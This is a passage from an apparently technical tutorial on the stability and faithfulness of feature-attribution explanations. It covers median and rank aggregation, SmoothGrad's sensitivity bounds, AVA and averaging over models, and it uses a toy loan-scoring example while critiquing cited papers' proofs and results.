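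Scores can also change a lot while rankings barely move. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced people's ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bins before passing them to a fixed random forest. Depending on the binning, 45% to 94% of the 120 people had a large change in SHAP's score for age with no change in predicted class, where "large" meant more than almost any change from rerunning SHAP. But the median rank correlation was above 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. The change would be much easier to notice at a bank that publishes the scores than at one that shows applicants only a ranked list.

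### Cosine distance and rescaling

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two attributions, so it ignores their lengths. Suppose one method's attribution stays at (1, 0) while another's changes from (−1, 0.1) to (−1, −0.1). The average of the two changes from (0, 0.05) to (0, −0.05), reversing direction.

| | l2 distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant method | 0 | 0 |
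| Second method | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Equal mix | 0.1 | 2 |

The mix moves half as far as the second method under the l2 norm, but about 100 times as far under cosine distance. The cosine distance is large because the two methods' scores for the first feature cancel, leaving a very short vector whose direction depends on a tiny second score.

This is also why rescaling an average to length 1 can break the limit under the l2 norm, because the squared l2 distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance. Vascotto and colleagues do this rescaling in one of their two aggregation methods. Dividing the distance by the length of the original attribution, as Captum does, also breaks the limit. In the example, it gives about 0.2 for the second method and 2 for the mix.

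Rescaling two averages to length 1 can increase the distance between them more when the averages are shorter. If both averages have an l2 length of at least $r$, rescaling multiplies the distance by at most $1/r$. For a plain average of $m$ methods whose attributions have length 1 and no negative scores, $r$ is at least $1/\sqrt{m}$, so with three methods the factor is at most 1.73. If scores can be negative, the factor has no such limit.

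A bank can avoid the problem by rescaling every applicant's average by the same constant. If it doesn't need the scores' signs, it can instead make each method's scores non-negative and rescale them to sum to one before averaging, so that the average also sums to one.

Sengupta and colleagues report that the reliability ranking of explanation methods was nearly the same under l2, cosine and Wasserstein distances, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. Wasserstein distance measures how far scores have to be moved to turn one attribution into another. This suggests the choice of distance matters less for comparing single methods, but the result doesn't cover averages, where scores can cancel.

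### Medians

Bhatt and colleagues also consider choosing the attribution closest to all the methods' attributions. Minimising the sum of squared l2 distances gives the mean, and minimising the sum of l1 distances gives the feature-wise median. Both keep the result close to the methods' attributions at one input, but this does not limit how far the result moves between inputs. The mean is stable because it is a convex combination with fixed weights. The median has no such guarantee, and a counterexample needs only three methods and two features.

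| | Original input | Neighbour | l1 movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Method 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Method 3 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Median | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Mean | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.67, 1.67) | 0.67 |

The median explanation moves twice as far as any single method's explanation because a different method changes the middle value for each feature. It also moves further under the l2 norm (1.41 against 1).

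Under the l-infinity norm, the median explanation never changes by more than the individual explanation that changes most. Suppose no method's score for any feature changes by more than $c$. Then each new score is at most the old score plus $c$. Adding $c$ to every method's score for a feature raises the median by exactly $c$, and lowering any of those scores can't raise it further, so the new median is at most the old median plus $c$. The same argument with $-c$ shows that the new median is at least the old median minus $c$.

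Taking the median protects max sensitivity but not average sensitivity. For example, three methods might give a feature scores of 0, 0 and 1 at an input with two neighbours. The first method's score rises to 1 at one neighbour, the second method's rises to 1 at the other, and all other scores stay the same. The median moves from 0 to 1 at both neighbours, so its average sensitivity is 1, while the methods' average sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

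The median's main advantage is that it can stay the same when one method fails badly. If three methods score a feature 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, and the last score jumps to 10, the median stays at 0.52 while the mean rises by 3.1. Without such failures, the median can be less stable than the mean. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares means and medians of feature importance across retrained models. With Gaussian variation, the median needs about 1.57 times as many models to be as stable as the mean.

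Medians are especially prone to sudden changes when scores can only be 0 or 1. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which proposes a median-based test over noisy copies of an input, gives the example of a pixel that LIME scores 0 with probability 0.6, so its median score is 0. If the probability of a 0 fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the median would jump from 0 to 1, while the mean would rise by only 0.02.

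### Combining rankings

Some methods of aggregation discard the scores and combine only the rankings. Each of these rules treats the explanation methods as voters and the features as candidates:

- Borda count adds up each feature's positions in the rankings and sorts the features by the total.
- Condorcet methods compare features two at a time and prefer the one that most methods rank higher. The results can form a cycle, so these methods need a further rule to break it. The Schulze method is one example.
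- The Kemeny–Young rule picks the order that disagrees with the methods' rankings on the fewest pairs of features. Searching every order is impractical for long lists, since even 17 features have about 356 trillion orders.

Ranking the features within each method before combining the rankings prevents the switch in the top-feature example, because neither method's ranking changed. In general, a combined ranking can change only at neighbours where at least one method's ranking changes. The share of neighbours where it changes is therefore at most the sum of the methods' shares, a much weaker limit than the average of those shares.

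The combined ranking can change as often as the individual methods' rates of change added together. Suppose an input has two neighbours, and two of three methods rank income above credit history at that input. One of those two methods switches only at the first neighbour, and the other switches only at the second. Each changes its ranking at half of the neighbours and the third method never does, but the majority ranking changes at both. With two features, Borda, Condorcet and Kemeny–Young all follow the majority.

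The guarantee would hold if the bank reported average positions instead of converting them back into a ranking. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) describes Spearman's footrule as the l1 distance between ranked lists, and averaging positions satisfies the inequality under that distance. In the example, income's average position goes from 1.33 to 1.67 and credit history's goes from 1.67 to 1.33, for a total movement of 0.67, which equals the average of the methods' movements. Converting the averages into a ranking raises the total movement to 2.

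Rank distances also differ in how heavily they penalise different swaps. Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps than Spearman's correlation. With ten features, swapping two neighbours lowers Kendall's tau by 0.044 and Spearman's correlation by 0.012. These drops are the same anywhere in the list, whereas rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top.

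### Two studies of rank aggregation

Chatterjee and colleagues tested their combination of LIME, SHAP and Anchor with random forests on three credit datasets, a breast cancer dataset and a student depression dataset. They explained only five or ten inputs per dataset in each comparison. For each input, they ranked the four explanations by stability, with 1 as the most stable. The table gives the average ranks for one of their weighting rules.

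| Dataset | Combined | SHAP | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Taiwan credit | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Breast cancer | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Student depression | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The combination was meant to avoid the worst average rank for stability, and it did, but SHAP alone was always more stable. Stability here means how similar the feature rankings for the same input are when an explanation method is fitted once to the original training data and once to a noisy version. This is different from average sensitivity, so the results don't show how much explanations differ between similar applicants.

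They also conclude that a weighted sum combines rankings better than a Condorcet method. The two were about equally stable. The clearest difference was in complexity, where the weighted sum did much better. But their complexity formula uses only the set of rank numbers, so every ranking without ties gets the same score for a given number of features. The difference must therefore come from ties, so the difference is weak evidence for the weighted sum.

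Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, combined ten attribution methods to find the 20 most important 14-by-14-pixel patches of an image. They used two networks, ImageNet photographs and three sets of medical images. One version combined all ten methods. A filtered version kept only enough of the top methods that their distances from the combined ranking fit an assumed pattern of random error, in which large disagreements are exponentially rarer than small ones.

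The table gives results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The masking score measures how well the network does with the chosen patches hidden. The noise score is the change in the masking score when Gaussian noise is added to the image before the explanation methods are applied. Lower scores are better for both.

| Combination | Masking, all methods | Masking, filtered | Noise, all methods | Noise, filtered |
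|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.184 | 0.170 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.194 | 0.168 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.196 | 0.173 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.184 | 0.174 |

Reciprocal rank fusion adds up numbers that get smaller the lower a patch is ranked. Simply averaging all ten methods gave worse results than using the best single one, scoring 0.37 rather than 0.34 for masking and 0.187 rather than 0.172 for noise (lower is better). Filtering gave better masking scores, but its noise scores were about the same as the best single method's.

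Xu and colleagues conclude that filtered combinations consistently beat the best single explanation, but their results include exceptions. On skin images with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), the best single explanation had a noise score of 0.033, while the filtered combinations scored between 0.066 and 0.099 (lower is better). The table doesn't include a simple average of the filtered methods, so the gains may come from dropping poor methods rather than from the voting rules. A method could also choose completely different patches after noise is added and still get a good noise score, if hiding them had the same effect.

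### Choosing a distance

The right distance depends on how people use the explanation. Someone who multiplies gradient scores by planned changes in the features to predict the new output should use the l2 distance. For a planned change of length 1, the predictions from two explanations can't differ by more than the l2 distance between the explanations. Someone who reads only the top three features needs a distance that compares only those. One option is the Jaccard distance, which is the number of features that appear in only one of the two sets, divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-three sets that share two features have a Jaccard distance of 0.5.

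| Use of the explanation | Suitable distance | Does the limit hold for fixed weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of a change in the features | l2 | Yes |
| Dividing the output among the features | l1 | Yes |
| Checking that no single score changes much | l-infinity | Yes |
| Comparing the relative sizes of signed scores | Cosine | No |
| Giving an applicant a short list of reasons | Top-$k$ Jaccard distance | No |
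| Giving an ordered list of reasons | Kendall's tau or rank-biased overlap | No |

Pratama and Tseng suggest combining only the sets of top features when methods agree on the features but rank them differently, as SHAP and LIME did in their loan model. This avoids presenting an order that depends mainly on how the bank rescaled the scores, but features near the cutoff can still enter or leave the set.

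A bank that sends applicants short lists can still use a norm to choose the weights, which makes the search easier. It should then count how often the mixture's list changes between similar applicants in data it didn't use for the search. If two features are almost tied, it could report the tie instead of choosing an order.

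## Averaging one method over nearby inputs, data points or models

A bank can also average one explanation function over several inputs or models. If it averages over random noise around each applicant's file, the limit on sensitivity still holds because the weights are the same for everyone. The limit no longer holds if the bank averages over similar past applicants, since the weights then change with the applicant. Averaging over several trained models often gives exactly the explanation of one averaged model.

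### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad works in four steps:

1. Draw $n$ noise vectors, usually from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature.
2. Add each of them to the input, which gives $n$ noisy copies.
3. Compute the model's gradient at each copy.
4. Return the mean of the gradients.

As $n$ grows, the result approaches

$$g_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

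In the loan model, a noisy copy of Ana's file has a gradient of (1, 0) if income is still the lower number and (0, 1) if credit history is now lower. Her average scores for income and credit history are therefore the shares of copies in which each is the lower number.

| Noise width $\sigma$ | Ana's scores | Ben's scores | Distance | Average output over Ana's copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 4.00 |
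| 0.1 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 0.74 | 3.98 |
| 1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 | 3.48 |
| 3 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.03 | 2.36 |

The last column matters because SmoothGrad's result is the exact gradient of a different model, $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$, which outputs the average of $f$ over noisy copies of the input. Averaging the gradients over those copies gives the same result as averaging the outputs and then taking the gradient. With a noise width of 1, this smoothed model gives Ana a score of 3.48, because noise that lowers either number can lower her score. Yeh and colleagues point out that a developer could also use the smoothed model for predictions, and SmoothGrad would then explain the model in use.

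In the loan model, SmoothGrad blurs a single jump. It can also remove fine ripples, as in $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. The noisy copies of the input land on both steep and flat parts of the ripple, so slopes above 1 offset slopes below 1. With noise width $\sigma$, smoothing multiplies the swing in the slope by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$, which leaves 61% of the swing at $\sigma = 0.01$ and about 1% at $\sigma = 0.03$. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.031$ changes the slope by 2 without smoothing, but by only about 0.02 with $\sigma = 0.03$.

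### A limit on the smoothed explanation's sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing limits max sensitivity, for any explanation function $g$ and not only for gradients. Let $g_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[g(x + \varepsilon)]$. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving the input by $u$ moves every noisy copy by $u$ as well, so $g_\sigma(x + u) - g_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[g(x + \varepsilon + u) - g(x + \varepsilon)]$.
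2. By the triangle inequality, the length of this average is at most the average of the lengths.
3. For a move no longer than $r$, each of those lengths is at most the max sensitivity of $g$ at the noisy copy $x + \varepsilon$.

Together these give

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(g_\sigma; x) \le \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(g; x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

This is the inequality for fixed weights, with a separate explanation function, $g(x + \varepsilon)$, for each noise vector $\varepsilon$. Averaging over the moves $u$ in step 3, instead of taking the maximum, gives the same result for average sensitivity. If only moves that preserve the prediction are allowed, the right-hand side needs some care, because a move that leaves the prediction at $x$ unchanged may change the prediction at $x + \varepsilon$.

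The theorem allows any kernel (a rule for weighting nearby inputs), but step 1 requires the noise to have the same distribution at both inputs. Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range violates this requirement, because a bright pixel then gets different noise from a dark one. The extra term for changing weights then reappears.

The inequality can be exact or very loose. For Ana and Ben with a noise width of 1, about 94.4% of noise vectors leave both files on the same side of the line, where their gradients are equal. The other 5.6% put them on opposite sides, where the gradients differ by 1.41. The average distance between the gradients is 0.056 × 1.41, or 0.08, which equals the distance between the smoothed explanations. For the ripple, the same calculation at a noise width of 0.03 gives a limit of 1.27, while the smoothed slope changes by only 0.02. This limit is loose because the ripple's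 slope rises at some copies and falls at others, and the triangle inequality does not account for this cancellation.

The limit is also an average over the area around $x$, so smoothing can make an individual explanation less stable. For an applicant whose income is 0.5 below her credit history, no neighbour within 0.1 in each feature crosses the line, so the plain gradient stays at (1, 0) and its max sensitivity is zero. Smoothing with a noise width of 1 raises the max sensitivity to about 0.08. Smoothing greatly reduces instability for applicants near the line and adds a little for those further away.

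If the bank uses the same $n$ noise vectors for every applicant, each shifted gradient has a fixed weight of $1/n$, so the inequality holds exactly for those vectors. If it draws new noise each time, the noise floor returns. With 200 draws and a noise width of 1, two runs on Ana's file typically differ by about 0.07, almost as much as her explanation differs from Ben's.

### How fast a smoothed gradient can change

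A second limit needs only $M$, the length of the model's longest gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, a separate paper from the one on relative stability, give it as

$$\|g_\sigma(x) - g_\sigma(z)\|_2 \le \frac{M}{2\sigma}\, \|x - z\|_2.$$

The theorem's bound has the right form, but its constant is too small. For example, the function $f(x) = M|x|$ has slope $-M$ below zero and $M$ above it, so its smoothed slope is $M(2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. At zero, the smoothed slope rises at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,M/\sigma$, or about $0.80M/\sigma$, which exceeds the theorem's limit of $0.50M/\sigma$. Ana and Ben are also a counterexample. They are 0.141 apart and the longest gradient has length 1, so with a noise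 width of 1 their smoothed explanations should differ by at most 0.071, but they differ by 0.080.

The error is a missing factor of two. The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around one input with the cloud around the other. Where the clouds overlap, they contain the same points with the same gradients, which cancel when we subtract one average from the other. The difference comes only from the non-overlapping part of each cloud. If that part is a share $q$ of each cloud, the averages can differ by as much as $2Mq$, but the proof uses $Mq$. Correcting this gives a constant of $M/\sigma$. The proof also bounds $q$ with a general inequality, and using the exact overlap of two Gaussian clouds instead lowers the constant to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,M/\sigma$. The function $M|x|$ shows that no smaller constant works for every model.

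Unlike curvature bounds, the corrected limit covers ReLU networks. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump between two almost identical inputs, but the smoothed gradient can't, because it averages over a cloud of points around each input and the two clouds overlap almost completely.

The constant doesn't depend on the number of features, but the distance between neighbours does, which makes the limit less useful for images. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 moves a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by about 22.4 in l2 distance. Two gradients can never differ by more than $2M$, so the limit adds information only if $\sigma$ is above about 8.9. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with that $\sigma$ would destroy the image.

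Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad gives the same scores as a simplified version of LIME. This version, C-LIME, draws Gaussian samples around the input and fits an unweighted straight-line model to the outputs. With unlimited samples, both methods return

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big),$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. This is why the linear fit in the first comparison of Ana and Ben also gave about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The limit on SmoothGrad therefore applies to C-LIME as well, but not to LIME with binned features or a feature selection step.

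In experiments on a simulated dataset, records of Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, and records of online shopping sessions, SmoothGrad was more stable than C-LIME when both used the same limited number of samples. This makes sense, since each sample gives SmoothGrad a whole gradient but gives C-LIME only one output. SmoothGrad's stability levelled off by about 200 samples.

### Measured effects on images

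Yeh and colleagues measured max sensitivity with and without smoothing on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. They averaged the results over 50 images, comparing each with 50 random neighbours that differed by at most 0.1 per pixel. They smoothed over 200 copies of each image with uniform noise of up to 0.2. Each cell gives the value before smoothing, then the value after.

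| Explanation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.86, 0.23 | | |
| Integrated gradients, before multiplying by the input | 0.77, 0.22 | | |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.85, 0.23 | | |
| Gradient times input | 0.56, 0.28 | 1.15, 1.15 | 1.16, 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47, 0.26 | 1.08, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 0.58, 0.29 | 1.18, 1.15 | 1.09, 0.41 |

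All explanations were rescaled to length 1 before the distances were measured, so the distances correspond to angles. For gradient saliency on the digits, the explanation of the worst sampled neighbour was roughly 51 degrees away from the original input's explanation before smoothing and 13 degrees away after. On ImageNet, smoothing cut the distances by about half or more.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing left the sensitivity of gradient times input at 1.15, an angle of about 70 degrees, and hardly improved that of guided backpropagation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that smoothing improved sensitivity for every method on every dataset.

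The theorem doesn't rule out this result, because it covers smoothed explanations before rescaling. One possible cause is that the gradients at the noisy copies pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their mean would then be very short, and rescaling it to length 1 would magnify the remaining sampling error. If so, more draws or narrower noise might have helped.

The size of the benefit on the digits is also less certain than it appears from the table, because smoothing helped less in a second test. This test compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's values from 2.32 to 1.82 for gradient times input, from 2.05 to 1.69 for integrated gradients, and from 2.36 to 1.83 for guided backpropagation times input. Some of these values exceed 2, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1, so the explanations must have had a different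 scale. The reductions are 18% to 22%, compared with 45% to 50% for the same methods in the first test. Adversarial training helped far more, lowering the value for gradient times input from 2.32 to 0.21, and smoothing then lowered it to 0.13.

### Choosing the noise width

Wider noise lowers the limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change, but extremely wide noise makes the explanation useless. In the loan model, everyone's scores approach (0.5, 0.5) as the noise grows, so the explanation approaches a constant one, which has zero sensitivity. When Yeh and colleagues raised the noise radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose.

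A sensible minimum noise width is the scale of the fluctuations the bank wants to ignore. The ripple repeats every 0.063, and a noise width of about half that removes nearly all of it. The bank can also start from a target, such as a difference of at most 0.2 between Ana's and Ben's explanations. For the loan model, a noise width of 0.4 is enough to meet that target. The general limit would require 0.56 because it also covers models whose gradient reverses completely. At 0.4, the smoothed model gives Ana 3.82 instead of 4.00, so the explanation describes the bank's actual model somewhat less accurately.

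Wider noise also requires more draws, because the gradients at the copies then tend to vary more, and the typical error of their mean can be as large as $M/\sqrt{n}$. This probably explains why explanations in the bankruptcy experiment by Agarwal and colleagues became stable with fewer draws when the noise variance was small (they tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1), although their theorem implies that a larger variance makes explanations more stable. The theorem describes the average over unlimited draws, which has no sampling error. A bank limited to a fixed number of draws has to consider both the stability of that average and the sampling error, and can check the sampling error by explaining the same file twice.

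The equivalence with C-LIME still holds when the noise has a different width for each feature, or is correlated across features, which could avoid generating some impossible applicants. The limit on the rate of change assumes that the noise is independent across features and has the same width for each, so a bank that wants to use it should put the features on a common scale first.

### Averaging over similar data points

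AVA, which averages the SHAP attributions of the $k$ nearest training points, uses real data instead of noisy copies. It weights each point by the inverse of its distance from the input:

$$g_{\mathrm{AVA}}(x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}_k(x)} w_z(x)\, g_{\mathrm{SHAP}}(f, z), \qquad w_z(x) = \frac{1/\rho(x, z)}{\sum_{z'} 1/\rho(x, z')}.$$

Bhatt and colleagues compare this to a doctor who uses experience with past patients to diagnose a new one. If an applicant has two neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 0.4, the inverse distances are 10 and 2.5. The formula above divides each by their total, 12.5, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The paper's formula multiplies by the total instead, which would make the weights add up to about 156. This is clearly a mistake, since the paper's text says that the weights should sum to one.

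This average combines SHAP explanations of different people's predictions. Differences between neighbours can cancel, and so can SHAP's sampling errors. If the bank computes the training points' attributions once and stores them, two applicants with the same neighbours share the same sampling errors. Those errors affect a comparison of the two applicants only if the neighbours' weights differ.

The table gives results from the experiments by Bhatt and colleagues.

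| Dataset | Radius | Average sensitivity, SHAP | Average sensitivity, AVA | Max sensitivity, SHAP | Max sensitivity, AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Iris | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| MIMIC | 10 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

AVA lowered average sensitivity by 56% on Adult, 41% on Iris and 34% on MIMIC. Maximum sensitivity fell much less, and barely at all on Iris. The results also varied a lot, with a reported spread around SHAP's average of 0.11 on Adult and 0.25 on Iris.

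Another reason for caution is that AVA's formula divides by zero when the input is a training point. The natural fix is to give that point all the weight, which the formula approaches as the distance to it shrinks to zero. This case would be rare for new applicants, but it arises constantly when measuring sensitivity, because the neighbours in these experiments are training points.

With the natural repair, AVA returns the plain SHAP attribution at every such neighbour, so the test would compare an average with individual attributions that may be part of it. Even if the SHAP attributions were only independent noise, the typical distance from a plain average to one of its own members would be at least 29% shorter than the distance between two separate attributions. An evaluator can avoid this advantage by leaving each training point out of its own average, or by comparing pairs of new inputs.

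### Why AVA has no guarantee

The fixed-weight inequality doesn't cover AVA, because AVA's weights change with the applicant. The training points' attributions are constant, so if the inequality did apply, AVA's sensitivity would have to be zero, which the experiments contradict.

Counting a training point outside the $k$ nearest as having a weight of zero, the difference vector between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

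$$g_{\mathrm{AVA}}(x') - g_{\mathrm{AVA}}(x) = \sum_z \big(w_z(x') - w_z(x)\big)\, g_{\mathrm{SHAP}}(f, z).$$

The distance between two applicants' AVA explanations is at most the share of the weight that moves between training points, times the largest distance between the attributions of the points involved. AVA is therefore stable if similar applicants have nearly the same neighbours and weights, or if the neighbours have similar explanations, but neither condition is guaranteed.

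AVA can be less stable than SHAP. One example is the one-feature model $f(x) = x$ with a baseline of zero, where SHAP's score is $x$. The training points are 0, 4 and 10, and AVA uses the two nearest. For an input of 4.9, these are 4 and 0, and AVA's score is 3.38. For an input of 5.1, they are 4 and 10, and the score is 5.10. SHAP's score changes by 0.2 and AVA's by 1.72, because the second neighbour switches from 0 to 10. A larger $k$ would usually make such jumps smaller. A rule that lowers each weight smoothly to zero before a point leaves the neighbourhood would remove them.

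Bhatt and colleagues prove that AVA's output is a set of Shapley values. This holds because a weighted sum of Shapley values is the Shapley value of the weighted sum of the games. But that summed game is built from the neighbours' games, not the input's. In the example, AVA explains an output of 3.38, while the model gives the input 4.9. AVA never runs the model on the applicant's own file, and it doesn't require the neighbours to have received the same decision.

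### Averaging over models

Banks often train several versions of a model, with different random starting values or different samples of the data. For many explanation functions, averaging the versions' explanations is the same as explaining the average of their outputs:

$$g\Big(\tfrac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^B f_b,\; x\Big) = \tfrac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^B g(f_b, x).$$

This holds for any explanation function that is linear in the model. Gradients are linear because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. Shapley values with a fixed baseline are linear because each score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with the same inputs and weights for every model. Integrated gradients, feature ablation, SmoothGrad and C-LIME are also linear, provided that any random samples they use are the same for every model.

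Suppose a bank averages the loan model with a second model that outputs the mean of income and credit history. Ana's gradient is (1, 0) for the loan model and (0.5, 0.5) for the second, and the average of the two is (0.75, 0.25). This is also the gradient of the averaged model, which gives her a score of 4.025. Ben's gradient for the averaged model is (0.25, 0.75), so the distance between their gradients is 0.71, half the distance for the loan model alone.

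For linear methods, then, the bank's real choice is which model to use for decisions. The averaged explanation describes the averaged model exactly, but if the bank uses only one of the versions, that averaged model didn't make the decision.

The equality fails if the bank drops the signs of the scores, rescales each explanation to length 1 or converts scores into ranks before averaging. For example, if two models have slopes of 1 and −1, the average of the absolute values is 1, but the averaged model has a slope of 0. The equality also fails if the bank averages the models' probabilities but explains their raw scores.

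### Training runs and inputs are different sources of change

Averaging over models mainly addresses the problem that retraining can change the explanation for the same input, which is different from average sensitivity. Imagine ten versions of the loan model, $\min(x_1, x_2 + c)$, where $c$ takes the values −0.45, −0.35 and so on up to 0.45. Ana's explanation puts all the weight on income in six versions and on credit history in the other four, so two versions picked at random give her different explanations 53% of the time. But Ana and Ben get the same explanation in eight of the ten versions, and different ones only in the two where $c$ is closest to zero.

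The averaged model's explanations are (0.6, 0.4) for Ana and (0.4, 0.6) for Ben, a distance of 0.28. A single version's explanation has a 20% chance of changing by 1.41 between the two applicants and an 80% chance of staying the same, so the expected distance is also 0.28. Averaging therefore makes Ana's explanation depend much less on which version the bank trained, but it doesn't lower the expected sensitivity to the input. It would if the versions' explanations changed in different directions from Ana to Ben.

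*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) studies the first problem and recommends averaging the models before computing each feature's importance. It concerns global importance, which is how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy across a population. One measure, LOCO (leave one covariate out), retrains the model without a feature and records how much the error rises. Another, SAGE, uses Shapley values to divide the reduction in error among the features.

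Averaging models' predictions before computing importance can give a different result from averaging their importance scores, because squared error isn't linear in the prediction. Suppose the right answer is 10, and the best possible prediction is 10 with a feature and 9 without it. The feature's true importance under LOCO is then 1. Two trained models predict 8 and 12 with the feature, and 6 and 12 without it. Their mean squared error rises from 4 to 10 when the feature is removed, so their average importance score is 6. Their averaged predictions are 10 with the feature and 9 without it, which give the correct importance of 1.

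For $B$ models whose predictions have correlation $\rho$, Paillard and colleagues derive that averaging the models before computing LOCO importance multiplies its error by $\rho + (1 - \rho)/B$, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The same factor applies to averages of equally sensitive methods. However, the result requires the squared bias, the part of the error that averaging can't remove, to be equal with and without the feature so that it cancels, and the proposition doesn't state this assumption.

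Their experiments support the advice. On three simulated datasets with 20 features, averaging the neural networks before computing LOCO scores made the scores more accurate and identified the relevant features better. Another experiment used ten boosted-tree models to predict body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 people in the UK Biobank. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with a mean of 54% for single models. It also gave clearer importance to two proteins with known links to insulin. When the scores from the single models were averaged instead, the scores for these proteins were hard to distinguish from zero.

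The order made little difference for two other measures, which run the same model on original and shuffled data. So the advice depends on the measure, and the order doesn't matter for gradients or for Shapley values with a fixed baseline. The experiments compare importance across datasets and training runs, so they provide no evidence about explanations of similar inputs.

Vascotto and colleagues' study of several models looks at similar inputs, but it changes the explanation method along with the model. For the neural network, they use DeepLIFT. For the random forest, they add up how mixed the classes are at each split on the input's path through the trees. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, they compare, feature by feature, the distances to the closest points of each class. They rescale all three attributions to length 1, and if one model predicts a different class from the other two,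 they reverse the signs of its attribution. The average of these attributions isn't the explanation of any average of the models.

On the white wine dataset, its robustness score of 66.7% was barely above that of the least stable model, the random forest (66.6%).

Vascotto and colleagues also tested whether explanations are more stable for inputs on which the models agree. They used the averaged explanation's robustness score to predict whether all three models gave the same class, and measured success by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area was about 0.6 on three datasets, 0.50 on white wine and 0.92 on a cancer dataset, though the cancer figure rests on only four test cases where the models disagreed.

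## Whether a less sensitive explanation is still faithful

Smoothing an explanation to make it less sensitive can make it more faithful by removing error when the scores change more than the model's behavior does, but it can also make it less faithful by removing information about how the model responds differently to different inputs.

A constant explanation, such as (0.5, 0.5) for every loan applicant, has the lowest possible sensitivity, zero, but gives Ana no information about her own application. It can still be correct. If the bank's model output the mean of income and credit history, (0.5, 0.5) would be the exact gradient for everyone. Distinguishing these two cases requires a measure that also uses the model's outputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, but the constant explanation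 is a counterexample if robustness is the only requirement.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Infidelity tests an attribution's predictions. Yeh and colleagues subtract a random change $I$ from the input and compare the predicted drop in output with the actual one:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(g, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top g(f, x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose either Ana's income or her credit history falls by 1, with equal probability. The model's output for her drops by 1.0 if her income falls and by 0.9 if her credit history falls. Her gradient, (1, 0), predicts drops of 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (0² + 0.9²)/2, or 0.405. The table gives the same calculation for other explanations, for a smaller fall, and for an applicant with an income of 2 and a credit history of 9.

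| Explanation function | Ana, fall of 1 | Ana, fall of 0.05 | Applicant at (2, 9), fall of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise width of 1 | 0.203 | 0.0006 | 0.000 |
| Constant (0.5, 0.5) | 0.205 | 0.0006 | 0.250 |

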